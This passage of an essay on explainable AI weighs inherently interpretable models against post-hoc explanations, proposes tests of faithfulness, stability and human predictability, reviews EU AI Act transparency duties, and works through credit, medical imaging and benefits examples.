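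Better explanation software can't remove this conflict, because the models differ. A lender can retrain on 20 resamples of its data and count how often the main reason for each applicant's decision stays the same. If it stays the same in 19 runs, the applicant can take it fairly seriously as a sign of what the data support. If it changes in half of them, the lender should present it only as a fact about the current model, and should be careful about giving advice that may not help the applicant under next year's model.

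### Asking people to predict the model

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still be useless to its readers. The direct check is to test whether it helps people predict the model's outputs. One group sees some records with their predictions and explanations, and a control group sees the same records and predictions without explanations. Both groups then predict the model's output for new records. The explanation has failed if the first group does no better than the control group.

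The new records must come without explanations, because otherwise people may be able to work out the answer from them. For example, anyone who knows the constant can add it to the SHAP values and get the model's output without understanding the model.

The results of Dasgupta and colleagues help to diagnose why people fail to predict a model's decisions from a surrogate tree. Suppose the model refuses 90 per cent of the applicants in one leaf. The leaf's consistency, the chance that two random applicants from it get the same decision, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. A reader who always guesses "refused" is right 90 per cent of the time, and no reader who knows only the leaf can do better. If people using the tree are right only 65 per cent of the time, the tree is too hard to read. If they reach 90 per cent and the team needs 98, the team needs a more faithful tree.

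Size is a likely cause of trouble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components.

### Models called inherently interpretable

Builders of ante-hoc models sometimes skip these tests because the explanation is part of the model. According to Madsen and colleagues' critique of both routes, Jacovi and Goldberg objected to this in 2020, arguing that people should question the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any other claim.

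Attention is the best-known case. Some older language networks computed a weight for each word in a sentence and based their prediction on the weighted sum. The weights seemed to show which words mattered, but they applied to internal states that a recurrent network had produced by mixing information between words. In "not a good film", the state at "film" could contain the effect of "not". A weight of 0.9 on "film" would then correctly describe how that state was weighted in the sum, but would mislead a reader about which words mattered.

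Neural module networks have a similar problem. They answer a question by assembling a small program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is readable, but each step is a neural network, and nothing guarantees that the "filter" network filters. A team could test that network separately on inputs with known answers.

Concept bottlenecks can fail in the same way when their concept scores leak information. One null test for an ante-hoc model is to retrain the bottleneck after moving its concept labels to random images, as described earlier.

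A short decision tree or scorecard needs fewer tests because its explanation is the model that makes the predictions. But its builders still need to retrain it on new samples and test whether people read it correctly.

### Whether a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues for the ante-hoc route on the grounds that an explanation faithful everywhere would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Any explanation worth keeping alongside an opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

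The argument is sound for a simple function offered as a complete substitute. But like the complexity gap theorem, it doesn't establish how often the substitute errs or whether the errors matter. (Rudin could fairly reply that if a short tree matches a credit model on every realistic applicant, the lender should use the tree.)

It also doesn't cover true but limited statements, such as a certificate that the model approves every record within some distance of an applicant's. Such a statement can be exactly right but can't replace the model, because it applies only to those records.

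The rest of Rudin's case is mostly practical, and I think it is the stronger part. If a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, there is no reason to accept any mismatch between a model and its explanation. Madsen and colleagues reply that many firms lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models and have to choose between basic ones and general-purpose networks. That is a good reason for a firm that needs a language model, but it is a weak one for a lender with a table of records, because the lender can fit an additive model with standard software.

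### Explanations as bounded idealisations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but denies that this disqualifies them, since scientists also learn from models that are strictly false, such as ones that ignore friction. Under Oh's standard of "bounded factivity", an explanation should be true within limits that its users know and state. On this view, it is inconsistent to accept readable models but reject post-hoc explanations, because a readable model simplifies the world much as an explanation simplifies a model.

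Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best network relied more on two less-studied kinds of hormone cell and on nerve tissue than on the insulin-producing cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The team then measured the distance from fat cells to the hormone-producing clusters and found it was shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

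This is a good use of post-hoc explanation, but the measurement of distance justified the conclusion, and would have done so even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. The same is true when an explanation leads a company to discover that its hiring software rejects clerks who don't mention floor-buffing, a real case that Madsen and colleagues describe. Someone can confirm the discovery by adding the word to a rejected application.

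A refused applicant is in a different position, because the question is about the model itself and the applicant can't run a second test. The analogy between the two simplifications also fails here, because a scorecard may be wrong about who repays but is still the rule that decided the case, while a surrogate decided nothing. Oh limits the defence to science and to accessible models, and concedes that nobody has yet turned "bounded" into measurable criteria. The tests of risk, consistency and sufficiency could supply some of those criteria.

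Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) make a parallel defence for medicine in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. The journal version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, argues that approximations can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test the second benefit, and the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found no significant improvement on average. A particular tool could still help, but the hospital would have to show that it does. The third benefit worries me more, since an unfaithful explanation could help a doctor justify a mistake.

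### Building the explanation in

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that language models change Rudin's argument because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. He proposes having the language model read documents and a Bayesian network make the decision. Experts would specify this network in advance as a diagram of named variables, with explicit probabilities for how each depends on others.

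In his hypothetical example, a language model reads an application for benefits and reports with high confidence that the applicant is unemployed, but it also reports unclear signs of regular income. Because these findings fit together badly, the Bayesian network flags the income variable. The language model checks the bank statements again and finds no income, and the network then gives a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible. An applicant who disagreed could challenge one variable, such as the record of contributions.

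This design is attractive for decisions that follow written rules, but the trace is faithful only from the named variables onwards, as in a concept bottleneck. The language model's reading of the documents stays opaque, and Leonelli admits that the problem of translating text into the variables is unsolved. A second language model turns the result back into prose and could misstate the trace. He also warns that a badly specified network would produce orderly but wrong records, which officials might trust more than an answer without a record.

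Leonelli overstates his case against post-hoc explanation when he says that instability is an unavoidable consequence of using a simpler surrogate. SmoothGrad becomes more stable as its noise increases, and a single global surrogate tree is the same for every applicant. The problem with both is that they can be unfaithful to the model they explain. Leonelli's own design is stable only if the language model extracts the same facts from similar files, and his proposal includes no experiment to test this.

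### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify which route to use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank or hospital. The system's instructions for use must state its accuracy and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

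The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a separate right for people affected by a decision to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The right applies when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention faithfulness to the model, but a list of the wrong factors seems unlikely to be a meaningful account of those elements.

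The duties on high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but it depends on that classification, so it is unclear how much force it has before those dates.

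National regulators also leave both routes open. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, accepts in *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does* that post-hoc techniques can explain the outcomes of opaque models, and reports agreement that the right level of explainability depends on many factors. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *Task 3* to consider whether their use case favours an inherently interpretable system and, if they choose a black box, whether the supplementary tools are appropriate.

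In *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider find that policies rarely distinguish ante-hoc from post-hoc explainability. They argue that post-hoc explanation should be a last resort, if allowed at all, in law enforcement, finance and health care. They also note that the European Parliament proposed in 2023 that users should be able to reasonably understand how a high-risk system functions. The text now in force requires only that deployers can interpret the system's output.

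The authors run PolyML, a machine-learning company, and in their paper they promote choosing the important features before building the model. They say this makes a model fully interpretable whatever algorithm produces it. That can't be right in general, because the function x + 0.1 sin(50x) has only one feature, and a reader can know which feature it is and still know nothing about the ripple. Their broader preference for readable models in high-stakes decisions is reasonable, but a blanket rule would also exclude an opaque model that finds more tumours than any readable one.

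### A decision procedure

1. Write down who needs the explanation, what questions it must answer and for which inputs. Set limits for the loss of accuracy and for the explanation's error.
2. Compare the best readable models with the best opaque ones. If a readable model is within the accuracy limit, use it.
3. Otherwise, if the team can train the model, try restricting the part that matters most to the questions, or add a penalty that suits the planned explanation.
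4. If that also costs too much accuracy, or somebody else trained the model, keep it and choose a post-hoc method whose neighbourhood matches the questions. Where possible, answer a question by running the model on the changed input instead.
5. Run the tests. If the explanation fails, don't give it to anyone as the reason for a decision. If the decision requires reasons and no explanation passes, use a different model for it.

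**A noisy credit table.** The lender in the earlier comparison accepted a loss of up to 3 percentage points, and its readable model lost between −0.2 and 2.2, so it should use that model. It can take the reasons for a refusal directly from the model's terms, but it should still run the retraining test, because equally good models might give other reasons. It should also ask people to work out decisions from the scorecard. If they get them wrong, the lender needs to change the layout or the number of terms.

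**A medical image classifier.** A hospital wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but worries that the network may rely on text markers printed on the images. Trees and scorecards on raw pixels are unlikely to be accurate enough, so the hospital should start at step 3 with a B-cos network or a concept bottleneck. Arya and colleagues found that the B-cos network detected many more cases but was 3 points less accurate overall. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms, which the hospital should have settled in step 1.

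The hospital should then test the maps. Suppose removing the markers from 400 X-rays changes the diagnosis in 60 of them, and the maps highlighted the marker in only 10 of those 60. The maps usually fail to show when the diagnosis depends on the marker, which is what the hospital needs to know, even if they look sensible and their contributions add up exactly. The hospital should also randomise the network's weights and check that the maps change, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some kinds of map still look plausible afterwards. Whatever the maps show, the hospital now knows that the markers affect the diagnosis and can retrain the network on X-rays without them.

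Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to help decide applications. No interpretable model can read the documents, but the decision itself follows written rules, so the language model can extract the facts and an explicit set of rules can make the decision, as in Leonelli's design. The office should compare the extracted facts with those that trained staff find in a sample of files, and repeat the extraction on reworded versions of the same file. Applicants should see the extracted facts because they are often best placed to spot a mistake.

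The office can't use this division if it also wants the model to write free-form advice. A concept layer could help if the office can name the relevant concepts in advance, and an autoencoder could help if it can't. The easiest option is to ask the model to explain its own advice, but that explanation needs the same tests as any other post-hoc explanation. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that such explanations match what the model computes, and they point out that people who write or rate example explanations can't see the computation. Training on these people's judgements therefore rewards explanations that sound convincing. The office could test an explanation by changing the fact that the model cites as decisive and checking whether the advice changes.
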